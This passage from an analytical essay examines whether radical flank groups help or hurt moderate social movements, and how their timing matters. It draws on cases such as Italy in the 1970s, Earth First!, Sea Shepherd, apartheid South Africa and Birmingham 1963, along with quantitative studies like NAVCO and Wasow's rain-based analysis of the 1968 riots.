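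Edwards gives more weight to the Italian Communist Party. In the first wave, the party and its allied unions disliked the new groups but adopted many of their methods. The unions won a law in May 1970 that let workers hold meetings during working hours, and an amnesty covered people charged with offenses during the strikes. In the second wave, the party rejected the whole movement. In 1969 its newspaper, *l'Unità*, had excused students for burning cars to protect themselves from the police, but in 1976 it described police tear gas as an inevitable response to stone-throwing.

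The party even gave up some of its own methods so that nobody could confuse it with the radicals. In 1975 many branches of its allied union federation had supported a milder version of the electricity protest, in which people would withhold 50 percent of the bill instead of 75. Two years later, such cooperation had become unthinkable. The moderates had lost some of their options for action, a negative flank effect that studies of public opinion would miss. Edwards thinks the party chose its response and could have bargained. Defenders of the party could reply that no major party can bargain with a movement that won't expel its armed members. In May 1977 the movement had narrowly voted to keep them.

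Given Edwards's dates, exhaustion is a poor explanation for the origin of these armed groups but a better one for their isolation. By 1979 police had arrested many of the movement's activists and driven its meetings off the streets. The last recruits to the armed groups were very young, and many had never belonged to a mass movement. The groups were also partly responsible for this. Della Porta reports Tarrow's earlier finding that small violent groups hastened the departure of moderates. One former militant told her that the Red Brigades' kidnapping of Aldo Moro, the president of the Christian Democratic party, was a plain political failure that closed off space the movement had opened.

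### When moderates settle into institutions

A moderate group's success can also produce radicals. Institutionalization is the process by which a protest group becomes a permanent organization that works through accepted channels. Once a group has attracted attention, officials start to return its calls and it can hire staff. To pay them it needs a steady income, which often comes from foundations or from thousands of subscribers who never attend a meeting.

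Each of these gains makes some tactics riskier, because a sit-in could now lose the group a grant, a meeting or many cautious subscribers. Lawyers and lobbyists on the staff also have less use for volunteers whose main skill is organizing sit-ins. The group drops the riskier tactics one at a time, often for sensible reasons. Members who joined because of those tactics can accept the change, leave or start a new group.

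Donors can speed this up. Oliver and Myers observe that elite donations to movement organizations create jobs that draw activists into less disruptive work. This can happen without donors intending it, because activists with a salary and an office have good reasons of their own to avoid jail.

Members may disagree about whether any of this is a problem. Goldstone (2004) cites the sociologist William Gamson's view that acceptance as a legitimate political player is a form of success, even for a movement that has achieved none of its policies. But a frustrated member sees regular meetings with officials that lead to no new policies as evidence that the leaders have sold out.

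Robert Michels gave the classic account of this change in *Political Parties* (1911). His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which had a revolutionary program but had acquired a large paid staff and its own newspapers. He argued that a big organization needs specialists, who soon know more than the members and control the press and the money. Most members are content to let them. The leaders come to depend on the organization for their income and status, so they avoid anything that might provoke the state into destroying it. Michels thought every organization tends to fall under the control of a few people, and he called this the iron law of oligarchy.

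The Social Democrats did split in 1917, but mainly over the party's support for the First World War. A cautious leadership may have made the split more likely, but the breakaway party included moderates as well as radicals, among them Eduard Bernstein, Germany's best-known advocate of gradual reform.

Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash replied to Michels in *Social Movement Organizations* (1966). They thought he had described only one of several possible outcomes, since organizations can also merge, disappear, split or become more radical. Even control by a few people need not make a group cautious. If the leaders are more radical than the members, the members' apathy lets the leaders take the group further than most members would have chosen.

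Zald and Ash also expected exclusive organizations, which demand a lot from their members, to split more often than inclusive ones. This makes sense, because people who have given years to a group have more reason to fight over it than people who can stop paying a small annual subscription. This reasoning suggests that staff and committed activists will lead most of the walkouts from large, respectable organizations, and that few ordinary subscribers will follow.

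Hanspeter Kriesi's research on European movements, which Tarrow summarizes, likewise found several paths. Some organizations became more conventional and some more radical, but others turned inward or became service providers or businesses. Much of the American recycling movement became commercial. Moderates can also prevent a split by adopting more radical tactics from their rivals, as the NAACP did at the height of the civil rights movement.

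In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied four American movements: the unemployed and the industrial workers of the 1930s, and the civil rights and welfare rights movements. They argued that poor people win concessions mainly through disruption, and that organizers waste the brief opportunities for it by signing up members. Officials court the new organizations while the unrest lasts and ignore them when it ends. If Piven and Cloward are right, a late radical group could restore pressure that the moderates had given up.

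Their argument depends on a sharp contrast between organizing and disrupting, which doesn't fit the civil rights movement well. The sociologist Aldon Morris has shown how much the protests of the 1950s and early 1960s relied on churches and NAACP branches for people, money and places to meet. The timing is also ambiguous, because organizations often grow late in a period of unrest and so may be at their largest when disruption is about to fade for other reasons.

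Michels, Zald and Ash, and Piven and Cloward help explain why members might become frustrated, but none of them measured how often that frustration produces a new radical group.

### Earth First!

Dave Foreman, Bart Koehler, Howie Wolke, Mike Roselle and Ron Kezar, all American conservationists, founded Earth First! in April 1980. Foreman had been a lobbyist for the Wilderness Society, an established conservation group, and Koehler had also worked there. Wolke had represented Friends of the Earth in Wyoming.

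The founders of Earth First! were reacting mainly to a recent defeat. In January 1979 the US Forest Service finished a review of 62 million acres of roadless national forest and recommended only about 15 million for protection as wilderness. The established groups had made careful, moderate proposals, and Foreman concluded that ranchers, loggers and miners had done better by being unreasonable. He also complained that career professionals were replacing the amateurs who had once run conservation groups, and said that a more extreme group would make the Sierra Club look moderate. Earth First! is therefore unusual because its founders intended it partly as a radical flank.

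This roughly follows the path from paid staff to narrower tactics to a walkout, and the people who left were staff and experienced activists, which fits Zald and Ash's argument. The walkout doesn't seem to have come from a declining wave of protest. The large environmental groups were about to grow quickly, because many Americans disliked the policies of James Watt, who became President Reagan's interior secretary in 1981.

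Watt also makes it hard to tell whether Earth First! helped. The Sierra Club's membership roughly doubled in the early 1980s, which would count as a positive flank effect under Haines's method, but alarm about Watt is the more obvious explanation. In 1984 Congress protected more than eight million acres of new wilderness. It already had a strong reason to settle the matter, because a federal appeals court had found the Forest Service's review inadequate in a case brought by California. Earth First! may have made the moderates' proposals easier to accept, but the court case and the reaction to Watt could explain these gains without it.

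Earth First! later split too. Foreman left in 1990, unhappy that newer members were giving more attention to left-wing causes. In 1992 activists from its British branch created the Earth Liberation Front for sabotage, so that the original group could concentrate on open civil disobedience.

### Sea Shepherd

Paul Watson was an early member of Greenpeace. During its 1977 protest against the Canadian seal hunt, he threw a hunter's club and pelts into the water. Greenpeace's leaders saw this as a breach of their commitment to nonviolence, and the board voted 11 to 1 to remove him, with Watson casting the only vote against. That year he founded the group that became the Sea Shepherd Conservation Society.

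Watson said that Greenpeace only bore witness to the killing of animals, while he wanted to stop it. He also mocked its door-to-door fundraisers as the "Avon ladies of the environmental movement", after the agents who sold Avon cosmetics at people's homes.

Greenpeace in 1977 was about six years old, short of money and still sending boats to confront whalers, which doesn't fit that insult's picture of a rich and cautious bureaucracy. The board removed Watson because he had broken its limits on direct action, and personal rivalries made the quarrel worse. Sea Shepherd's origin is therefore weak evidence that institutionalization creates splinter groups. The later split between PauseAI and Stop AI, two groups that protest against advanced AI, also suggests that young groups can divide over tactics.

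The group's later history fits the theory better. By 2022 Sea Shepherd had an international fleet and was running joint patrols with several governments, so this time there were staff, assets and official partners to protect. Watson, its most confrontational founder, broke with it that year and set up a foundation in his own name. He said the directors wanted a more mainstream organization that avoided controversy.

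Sea Shepherd had strong moderate counterparts from the beginning. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7 for a pause in commercial whaling, after environmental groups had lobbied for years and new countries that opposed whaling had joined. Watson's attacks on whaling ships had brought publicity, but the new members' votes are enough to explain the majority. It is unknown whether the attacks made any government more willing to side with the lobbyists.

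### A campaign that merged instead

Institutionalization does not always produce a radical splinter. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze began in 1980 with a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It spread through town meetings and campus protests, and in June 1982 it drew as many as a million people to a rally in New York. As Tarrow recounts, a wing of the Democratic Party then took it up, and the campaign became less disruptive. The House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution in 1983. The arms race continued, so many supporters should have felt betrayed.

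Yet no important radical group broke away, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament organization. One likely reason there was no split is that the campaign had asked most supporters for little more than a signature or a vote, so disappointed people could stop taking part. Another is that militant pacifists could already join the Plowshares movement, a largely Catholic network whose members damaged weapons and accepted prison. Its first protest was in September 1980, before Congress took up the freeze. A splinter group therefore seems to form only when an organization disappoints committed members who have no suitable alternative.

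### Which late radicals have useful partners

The two processes predict different kinds of radical group:

| | Left over from a shrinking wave | Splinter from an institutionalized group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Small, with few possible recruits | Small at first, but sympathizers remain in the larger movement |
| Isolation | High, especially after arrests | Lower, since the founders know the moderates personally |
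| Moderate partners | Often shrinking, or hostile | Usually stable, with staff and access to officials |
| Likely effect on moderates | Harmful, or too weak to notice | Could help, but the moderates have more to lose |

These are tendencies, and a group can fit both columns. Moderates sometimes become more conventional because a protest wave is ending, so the same activists may be losing their crowds and their old organization at the same time.

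A splinter group is in a better position to bargain because officials already have someone else to talk to. Tarrow argues that protest waves often strengthen groups in the middle, which can demand change without being disruptive. He thinks this helped Martin Luther King Jr. become the symbol of the civil rights movement while SNCC and CORE did much of the riskier work. This account is plausible, but King also led disruptive campaigns, and SNCC and CORE were active while the wave was still growing.

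The splinter's closeness to its parent is also a danger, because moderates may find it harder to disown former colleagues. A leftover group whose parent movement has ended can do less of this damage, but it can still give the government a reason to arrest peaceful activists, as happened to the Italian movement in 1979.

The origins of late radical groups also make their effects hard to judge from results alone. Groups left over from a shrinking wave will tend to appear in movements that are already failing, and splinters from strong organizations in movements that are doing well, so the first kind will look harmful and the second helpful even if neither had any effect. A study that combined the two could find almost any average effect, depending on how many of each it included. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording whether the moderates were gaining or losing members in the year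 before the radicals appeared. Earth First! and Prima Linea both formed after moderates in their movements had offices and staff, but under this approach they would need different comparisons.

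## What comparisons of past campaigns can show about timing

Earth First! and Prima Linea are each a single case. In a larger study, researchers might sort many movements by whether their radicals appeared early or late, then count how often the moderates won. But the result could be badly wrong about the effect of timing if late radicals form mainly in movements that are already failing.

There is some evidence for this pattern. Ryckman (2020), in *A Turn to Violence*, used NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), a database of resistance campaigns in which nearly 20 percent of nonviolent movements eventually made violence their main tactic. The results generally supported the idea that movements make this shift more often when they already contain violent groups and are making little progress. Ryckman studied whole movements turning violent, not new flanks forming, but frustration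 could plausibly cause both.

### A hundred invented movements

Suppose radicals have no effect. Of 100 movements, 50 make steady progress and 50 stall. Eight in ten of the progressing movements eventually win, as do two in ten of the stalled ones. In 20 movements, radicals appear in the first year, before anyone can tell how each movement will go, and half of these movements later stall. In another 30, radicals appear in the tenth year, after 25 of these movements have stalled.

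| Radicals | Progressing movements | Stalled movements | Total won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 8 of 10 won | 2 of 10 won | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Late | 4 of 5 won | 5 of 25 won | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| None | 28 of 35 won | 3 of 15 won | 31 of 50 (62%) |

Late radicals look disastrous. Even early radicals look harmful compared with no radicals, because so many stalled movements gained radicals late and are therefore missing from the group without radicals. Yet radicals make no difference within each kind of movement.

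A researcher could correct the comparison for late radicals by looking only at movements that had stalled by the ninth year. This doesn't work for early radicals, because they might have caused the stall, and comparing only stalled movements would leave out that damage.

Other errors bias the comparison toward late or early radicals. Radicals can appear in a movement's tenth year only if it lasts ten years, and a movement that has survived that long may have better prospects than a new one, which makes late radicals look good. Movements that collapse early, however, leave few records. If historians have lost track of six of the ten failures with early radicals, the surviving record shows 10 wins in 14, or 71 percent, and having early radicals looks better than having none.

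### Armed groups beside unarmed campaigns

The largest comparisons cover campaigns to remove a government, end an occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns of this kind from the NAVCO dataset, covering 1900 to 2006. They counted a campaign as having a violent flank if an armed group emerged from within it and killed at least one opponent, or if a separate armed group was active in the country at the same time. They counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved all its stated goals within a year of its peak, so partial success was treated as failure.

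| Armed flank | Campaigns | Succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58 | 60% |
| Any | 48 | 46% |
| From within the campaign | 29 | 41% |
| Separate from it | 19 | 53% |

The gap between 60 and 46 percent is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the figures make a large average benefit unlikely but are consistent with substantial harm. The evidence against flanks from within was a little stronger, but it disappeared once Chenoweth and Schock controlled for other factors.

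Chenoweth and Schock found a clearer difference in participation. Campaigns with an armed flank had about 50,000 participants at their peak, adjusted for the country's population, compared with 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns won more often, so armed groups could hurt a campaign's chances by discouraging people from taking part. But they acknowledge that small campaigns may turn to arms to make up for their size, which is the same problem as in the invented example.

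*A Quantitative Reevaluation of Radical Flank Effects within Nonviolent Campaigns* (Tompkins, 2015) used a later version of the database, which follows campaigns year by year, to study mainly nonviolent movements with a violent group pursuing the same goals. Such a group made government repression more likely and more severe, and participation tended to be lower afterwards, but the group did not necessarily hold back the campaign's overall progress. This is compatible with Chenoweth and Schock's results, since a campaign can make progress without winning everything it asked for.

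A later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2023), reaches a more negative conclusion about armed groups. It finds that organized armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances of success, while unarmed collective violence has more ambiguous effects.

All this work depends on a reasonably complete list of campaigns. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, argues that violent campaigns attract notice even when they fail, while failed nonviolent ones often go unrecorded. In Dworschak's simulations, adding a single failed nonviolent campaign was enough, on average, to overturn NAVCO's best-known result, that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones.

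Chenoweth and Schock's 106 campaigns come from the same list, although that result is not about flanks. If killings make a failing campaign more noticeable, most of the missing failures will have had no armed flank. Adding 18 such failures would lower the success rate of campaigns without an armed flank from 60 to 46 percent and close the gap with campaigns that had one. Dworschak cites an earlier critic, Lehoucq, who named eleven missing nonviolent campaigns in South America alone, only three of them successful. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for what counts as a campaign.

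### Early and late in South Africa

Chenoweth and Schock left the timing of violence to future research but compared an early and a late campaign against apartheid. In 1952 the African National Congress (ANC) and its allies began a campaign of civil disobedience, and the ANC's membership rose from about 7,000 to 100,000. Riots in October and November gave the government a justification for harsher laws. After the government banned the ANC in 1960, the ANC's leaders turned to armed struggle, partly because they feared that more militant groups would overtake them. By 1964 the government had crushed both the armed wing and the civil disobedience. Chenoweth and Schock judge that violence strongly harmed the campaign.

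In the second campaign, from 1983 to 1994, the United Democratic Front coordinated hundreds of local organizations while the ANC's armed wing carried out largely symbolic attacks. Chenoweth and Schock think the armed wing helped slightly by spreading a culture of resistance and making the unarmed movement easier for outsiders to support.

Other changes by the 1980s complicate this apparent evidence for late action. The Cold War was winding down, foreign governments were imposing sanctions, and black labor unions could disrupt the economy.

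Whether a radical flank counts as early or late also depends on the starting date. South Africa's armed wing was about twenty years older than the United Democratic Front, so it was early relative to the moderates it may have helped. In two of Chenoweth and Schock's other three cases, the Philippines and Burma, armed rebels were also fighting years before the mass unarmed campaigns of the 1980s. Chenoweth and Schock judge the rebels' effects to be neutral in the Philippines and slightly harmful in Burma. In the fourth case, the only one in which violence was strongly harmful, it arose during an unarmed campaign that was already under way. Someone could therefore cite South Africa in favor of late action by dating the flank from the start of the whole struggle, or cite all four cases in favor of early action by dating it from the founding of the moderate organization.

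### Moderates who can control their supporters

For *Better the Devil You Know?* (2019), Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch collected data on terrorist attacks by fringe groups during nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. They argue that a government afraid of escalation has reason to make concessions to moderates, but only if the moderates can stop their supporters from drifting toward the violent groups. As they expected, campaigns that faced such attacks were more likely to make substantial gains if they had a hierarchy and a central leadership.

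This supports the bargaining argument for waiting until moderates are organized, though a movement can be organized while it is still new. In Thailand, fringe attacks came in January 2006, the main opposition alliance formed in February, and the prime minister called new elections on February 24. In Albania, violent attacks came in November 1990, a month before moderates founded their umbrella organization. Belgioioso and colleagues present both as cases where moderates gained from a threat of escalation, but in both the violence began before the moderates had a formal organization.

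Thailand's moderates already had a recognizable leader, who had been drawing thousands of people to weekly rallies. How quickly moderates can organize may therefore matter more than whether they organize first. Moderates who are too slow or too weak can lose control of the movement altogether. In Belgioioso and colleagues' contrasting case, Sri Lanka, the Tamil Tigers displaced a weak nonviolent coalition and fought a decades-long civil war, which they lost.

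### From insurgencies to roadblocks

These armed groups are not much like Just Stop Oil. Chenoweth and Schock would not count a group that blocks roads as a flank in their data, and they limit their conclusions to violence. The campaigns they studied also asked rulers to give up power or territory, and most of the governments involved were undemocratic. A democratic government can usually grant a reform and stay in office.

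Both the harms and the benefits of a radical flank are therefore likely to be smaller in a democratic reform movement. People who stay away from a march because soldiers may shoot at them might still attend if the worst they expect is an argument with a motorist. But a minister who faces roadblocks rather than the threat of civil war also has less reason to make concessions to the moderates.

Older research by William Gamson is closer to reform politics, though it covers only 1800 to 1945. Gamson drew a random sample of 53 groups that had challenged the established order in the United States, so he did not study only famous successes. According to Chenoweth and Schock, he found that less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones were pursuing the same general interests. Jack Goldstone's reanalysis suggested that the political circumstances of the time mattered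 more than the groups' own characteristics. If so, comparisons of early and late radicals may mostly reflect the circumstances in which the radicals acted.

### Weak flanks and strong ones

A flank's size may also matter more than its timing. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on the Israeli settlement movement, argues that weak flanks help a movement more than strong ones do. A small radical group makes the movement's center look moderate, and leaders can plausibly deny any connection with it, while a large one damages the movement's credibility and muddles its message. The paper finds that weak flanks helped the settlers expand in the West Bank from 1967 to 1983 and again from 1997, while a strong flank hurt them from 1990 to 1996.

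Researchers can easily mistake an effect of size for one of timing, because new groups usually start small and some of them grow. Suppose that every small flank helps the moderates by 10 points and every large one hurts them by 10, regardless of when it acts. If eight in ten early flanks are small but only three in ten late ones are, early flanks help the moderates by 6 points on average and late flanks hurt them by 4. A researcher who recorded only dates would conclude that radicals should act early, when the right advice would be to stay small. Where protest waves leave small groups behind, more of the late flanks would be small, and the same researcher could wrongly conclude that radicals should act late.

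The settler case partly avoids this confusion, because a weak flank helped both at the beginning and at the end. But during the middle period, in 1992, the Israeli government pledged not to build new settlements, and the Oslo peace accords followed. Either could explain why the settlers did badly then, whatever the size of their flank.

The definition of a flank is also a problem. Krause and Eiran, in *How Human Boundaries Become State Borders*, study the same settlers and define a flank partly by its small size and its position outside government. By that definition, a flank that grows strong enough stops being a flank. This happened to Gush Emunim, the first settler group, whose members moved into government posts and became more cautious.

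Krause and Eiran count 123 settlements that activists started and 106 that the state planned, and they compare these two groups rather than weak and strong flanks. Activists settled first in seven of the West Bank's ten Palestinian districts. They argue that this happened because the government was often unwilling to approve a settlement but also unwilling to remove an existing one. This advantage is specific to territory, since climate protesters, for example, can't introduce a carbon tax themselves and leave the government to decide whether to repeal it.

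### A study that would test timing

No study appears to have tested directly whether the same kind of radical group helps moderates more early or late in a campaign. Chenoweth and Schock checked whether the effect of armed flanks changed from decade to decade and found no sign that it did, but the decade in which a campaign ended does not show how far it had developed when the radicals appeared.

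A proper test would begin with causes chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as a random sample of the petitions submitted to a parliament in one year. Most would go nowhere, so the failures would be on record. Researchers would then record, month by month:

- the date, size and tactics of every radical action;
- news coverage of the issue and the share of people who have heard of it;
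- the moderates' staff, income, members and meetings with officials;
- the progress of any bill.

When radicals appeared in a cause, researchers would compare it with causes that had no radicals but had reached the same three stages, and whose moderates had been growing or shrinking at the same rate. They would decide beforehand what counts as help, for instance whether the moderates had more meetings or a bill in committee a year later. The sample would need many thousands of petitions, because few causes attract radicals. Even then, radicals might choose causes for unrecorded reasons. Protests that organizers called off because of a storm would also be a useful comparison, since the weather has nothing to do with a cause's prospects.

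An experiment could remove that problem in studies of public opinion, though not in studies of bargaining with officials. Researchers would invent a cause and send half the participants regular articles about it for a month, so that it was familiar to them and new to the rest. Half of each group would then read about a radical protest. Within each of the resulting four groups, half would learn about a moderate organization at the same time and half three weeks later. At the end, all participants would say how much they supported the moderates. None of the earlier survey experiments varied how familiar the cause was.

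This makes eight versions. With Kane's figure of 615 people in each, or 4,920 in total, the experiment would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between the effect on people who knew the cause and the effect on people who did not. But the whole effect of radical tactics in the two largest experiments was only 0.14, so any difference due to timing may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.08 would take nearly 20,000 people.

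## Radical protest after shocks and during open policy windows

Familiarity with a cause takes months or years to build, and a movement may stay at the same stage for years. A disaster can make the cause urgent overnight, but the resulting opportunity may last only weeks. When the Fukushima nuclear accident began in Japan on March 11, 2011, Germany's anti-nuclear movement was already at a late organizational stage. The Green party, which grew partly out of protests against nuclear power, had first won seats in parliament 28 years earlier. The accident did not change the movement's stage, but within three days the German government suspended its recent decision to extend the lives of the country's reactors. Advice based only on the movement's stage would not have accounted for this change.

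### How a policy window opens

The standard account of such moments comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government, mainly about health and transportation. Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely independently of one another. Officials notice a problem through statistics, complaints about existing programs or a sudden event. Specialists spend years drafting proposals, often before any official wants one. Political conditions change with elections, the national mood and pressure from organized groups.

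A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a proposal an unusually good chance of being adopted. Someone still has to persuade officials that the proposal solves the problem. The window closes when officials feel they have done enough, when their attention shifts to another subject, or when no suitable proposal is available. Some windows are predictable, such as those that open when a law comes up for renewal.

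To judge whether a policy window is open before the outcome is known, an observer has to check whether the problem has officials' attention, whether a written proposal exists, and whether someone with the power to adopt it is willing to consider it. Once the outcome is known, it is easy to attribute any success or failure to whether the window was open.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied focusing events. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes his short description of them as sudden, rare events that attract intense attention through their size or the harm they reveal. His fuller definition adds that the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group, and that officials and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Officials and industry therefore have little time to prepare their own version of what happened.

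In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared news coverage and congressional activity after hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Hurricanes advanced new policy much less than their damage would suggest, because few organized groups were pressing for ways to reduce future losses. Scientists and engineers did press for this after earthquakes. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill helped end a long deadlock over oil spill liability, and Congress passed a law the next year. The sample is small, with only a few major events in each of the four categories, but the comparison supports the more general point in the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

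### Before, during or not at all

People who agree that a shock matters can still disagree about when radicals should act. Each position depends on what the moderates have ready.

| Advice | Reason | Assumption about the moderates' proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act before a shock | Groups and public awareness take time to build | It will be ready when the shock comes |
| Act during the window | Officials may let the moment pass unless delay costs them something | It is ready, and officials are the obstacle |
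| Hold back during the window | Attention is already high, and disruption may change the subject | It is ready, and moderates can get a hearing without help |

Radical protest before a shock is a gamble, since nobody knows when the shock will come or whether the radicals will still be active. If radicals hold back after a shock, they rely on officials to keep working on policy during the second stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when politicians readily promise solutions. If moderates have no proposal, pressure during the window may only hurry officials into adopting whatever a ministry or an industry has already prepared.

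### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Clamshell Alliance and similar groups already existed. At least 65,000 people marched in Washington in May. In June police arrested about 600 people at a protest against the Shoreham reactor on Long Island, New York. In October activists who wanted more forceful tactics than Clamshell's tried to occupy the Seabrook site, and police drove them back.

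The protesters did not get a national halt to construction, and that November the House of Representatives rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits. But regulators paused licensing and in 1980 adopted stricter rules on emergency plans for the area around each reactor. Suffolk County later concluded that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham and refused to take part in an emergency plan. Shoreham was finished but never operated commercially. Massachusetts also refused to cooperate on emergency planning for Seabrook, whose reactor did not get a full license until 1990.

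The most useful result of the policy window was therefore a rule that let local governments obstruct reactors years later. The arrests at Shoreham may have encouraged the county to use that rule, but the difficulty of evacuating Long Island was a good reason by itself. The attempted occupation of Seabrook produced no visible concession. Orders for new reactors had collapsed before the accident, according to Moyer's figures, so their continued absence is weak evidence that any kind of protest worked.

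Germany had a more complete proposal ready in 2011. A 2002 law had set out a gradual end to nuclear power, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had weakened it only months before Fukushima. In November 2010 thousands of protesters had blocked a train carrying nuclear waste. On March 12, 2011, the day after the accident began, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between a reactor and the city of Stuttgart, which organizers had planned before the accident.

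On March 14 Merkel suspended the extension of the reactors' lives, and the government soon took the oldest ones offline. Larger demonstrations followed, and on March 27 the Greens won enough votes to lead the state government of Baden-Württemberg, which Merkel's party had run for almost sixty years. Parliament voted in June to close every reactor by 2022.

This fits the advice to build readiness before a shock, but we can't tell from the dates whether the blockades helped or whether the old law and the Greens would have been enough without them. Most of the pressure during the window came from lawful protesters and voters. Merkel faced an election within two weeks, so she had good reason to see delay as risky even without a blockade.

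The same accident had much less effect elsewhere. *Radioactive reversal?* (2017), a University of Delaware dissertation, contrasts Germany with China, Russia and France, which did not turn against nuclear power in the same way. A WIN-Gallup survey that April found support for nuclear energy had fallen by an average of 8 percent in 47 countries, so opinion moved in many places where policy did not. France is the most useful contrast because it also had a long history of antinuclear protest. But reactors supplied about three quarters of its electricity, compared with less than a quarter of Germany's, and it had no recent phase-out law to restore. A shock and an existing movement were not enough to change French policy when the moderates' proposal meant replacing so much more of the country's electricity supply.

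### Birmingham in 1963

In Birmingham, Alabama, a movement created the shock itself. In April 1963 SCLC and local activists began a campaign of sit-ins, marches and boycotts against segregation. Eight white clergymen called the demonstrations "unwise and untimely". Voters had just chosen a more moderate mayor over Eugene "Bull" Connor, the commissioner in charge of the police, and many people wanted to give the new mayor a chance. King replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that he had never seen a campaign that looked well timed to people who had not suffered from segregation.

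*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) cites a history of the press which reports that the leaders chose both Birmingham and Selma because they expected hot-tempered police chiefs to react in ways that would shock indifferent white moderates. In Birmingham in May, Connor's men used dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children. Business leaders soon agreed to desegregate lunch counters, and on June 11 President Kennedy announced that he would send Congress a civil rights bill.

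The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 percent in December 1962 to 48 percent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. The Civil Rights Act did not become law until July 1964. Much of the public's attention had faded by then, but the demand had already moved through Congress. A short period of public attention can therefore affect policy long after it ends.

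Birmingham alone doesn't explain the rise. Protests spread to many other cities that spring, and on the day of Kennedy's speech Alabama's governor tried to stop two Black students from enrolling at the state university. A riot had also broken out in Birmingham on the night of May 11, after bombs hit King's brother's house and the motel where the campaign had its headquarters. Someone who thinks violent flanks help a movement can argue that the riot influenced Kennedy more than the marches did. The events were too close together to tell from their timing which influenced him more.

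The police reaction affected how much publicity the campaign got. Wasow quotes a reporter who found even an unprecedented picket line in Hattiesburg, Mississippi, dull without bloodshed. In Albany, Georgia, in 1962, the police chief kept his officers restrained, and when some protesters threw bricks and bottles, that became the front-page story. King called off further protests and declared a day of penance. A radical group that tries to open a policy window therefore depends partly on its opponents making a mistake.

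The Birmingham campaign is evidence that disruption can help before a policy window opens, when moderates have a worked-out demand that most people are ignoring. The NAACP and its allies had pressed for civil rights laws for years, and the campaign's tactics were more radical than its aims. The case does not show that the same disruption would have helped if the country had already been paying attention.

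### The violence after King's assassination

A gunman killed King on April 4, 1968, and violent protests broke out in cities across the country. Attention was suddenly very high, so these protests are a tough test of the advice to raise pressure during a shock. Wasow's study is the most detailed attempt to measure their political effects.

Wasow combined records of black-led protests with election results, polls, congressional debates and 274,950 front-page headlines from seven newspapers, covering 1960 to 1972. He counted a county as exposed if a sufficiently large protest took place within 100 miles of it in the two years before a presidential election. To estimate how white people voted, he also analyzed counties that were at least 90 percent white. In those counties, exposure to nonviolent protest raised the Democratic vote share by about 1.6 percentage points, while exposure to violent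 protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

News coverage and congressional debate may explain this, because nonviolent protest on one day predicted more headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next, while violent protest predicted more about riots. Violent protest can thus shift attention from civil rights to riots, and this happened even when police had also been violent. The evidence that violence also changed public opinion is weaker. Once Wasow controlled for earlier concern about crime and disorder, violent protest did not significantly predict later concern, though the monthly polling data may have been too coarse to show an effect.

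Wasow studied 137 violent protests in April 1968. The vote share of the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, was 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points lower in counties near one of these protests than in otherwise similar counties. But places where protests turned violent might have been moving away from the Democrats anyway. To separate the effect of the violence from such trends, Wasow used rain, which tends to keep people indoors. If rain in April affected the November vote only by preventing riots, it assigned riots to places roughly as a lottery would.

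Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose that 30 percent of dry counties and 10 percent of rainy ones were near a riot, and that the Democrats did 1.2 points worse in the dry ones:

effect of a nearby riot = −1.2 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = −6 points

Now suppose the Democrats lost 0.4 of those points because dry weather hurt them in some way that didn't involve the riots. The riots would then account for only 0.8, and their true effect would be −4. Because the method divides by 0.2, it multiplies any such error by five.

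Wasow estimated that nearby violence lowered Humphrey's vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in heavily white counties. He based this estimate on the amount of rain that fell in the week after King's assassination, when about 95 percent of the protests occurred. As a check, he repeated the calculation with rain from the days before the assassination and from April 11 to 30, and neither was significantly related to the vote.

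The main criticism concerns the assumption about rain. In *Rain, rain, go away*, Mellon found 289 studies that linked weather to 194 variables, any of which might give rain another way to affect the result. Mellon calculated that many of these links are strong enough to overturn published findings. *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), a blog post about an earlier version of that article, includes the reply that short, local changes in weather look less suspect than droughts or climate. It also quotes Mellon's warning that one day's weather is related to the weather in the surrounding weeks. Wasow's checks partly answer that warning, but a result that is not significant does not rule out a small effect.

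Rain also falls on many neighboring counties at once, so hundreds of counties may provide only a few independent observations. PoliSciData summarizes a study of election-day rain and turnout that addressed this problem by using 73 years of weather patterns to estimate how large an effect chance alone could produce. A researcher could run the same test on Wasow's data by replacing the rain of April 1968 with rain from the same week in other years and counting how often it appeared to predict the 1968 vote. Until someone does, a loss of around 2 points is more believable than one of nearly 8.

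Even the smaller loss could have mattered in a close election. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times, moving about 2 points from Richard Nixon to Humphrey in counties near the violence, and Humphrey won about 75 percent of the time. The scenario also assumes that King was not killed, but it changes only the votes near riots, and his survival could have affected the election in many other ways.

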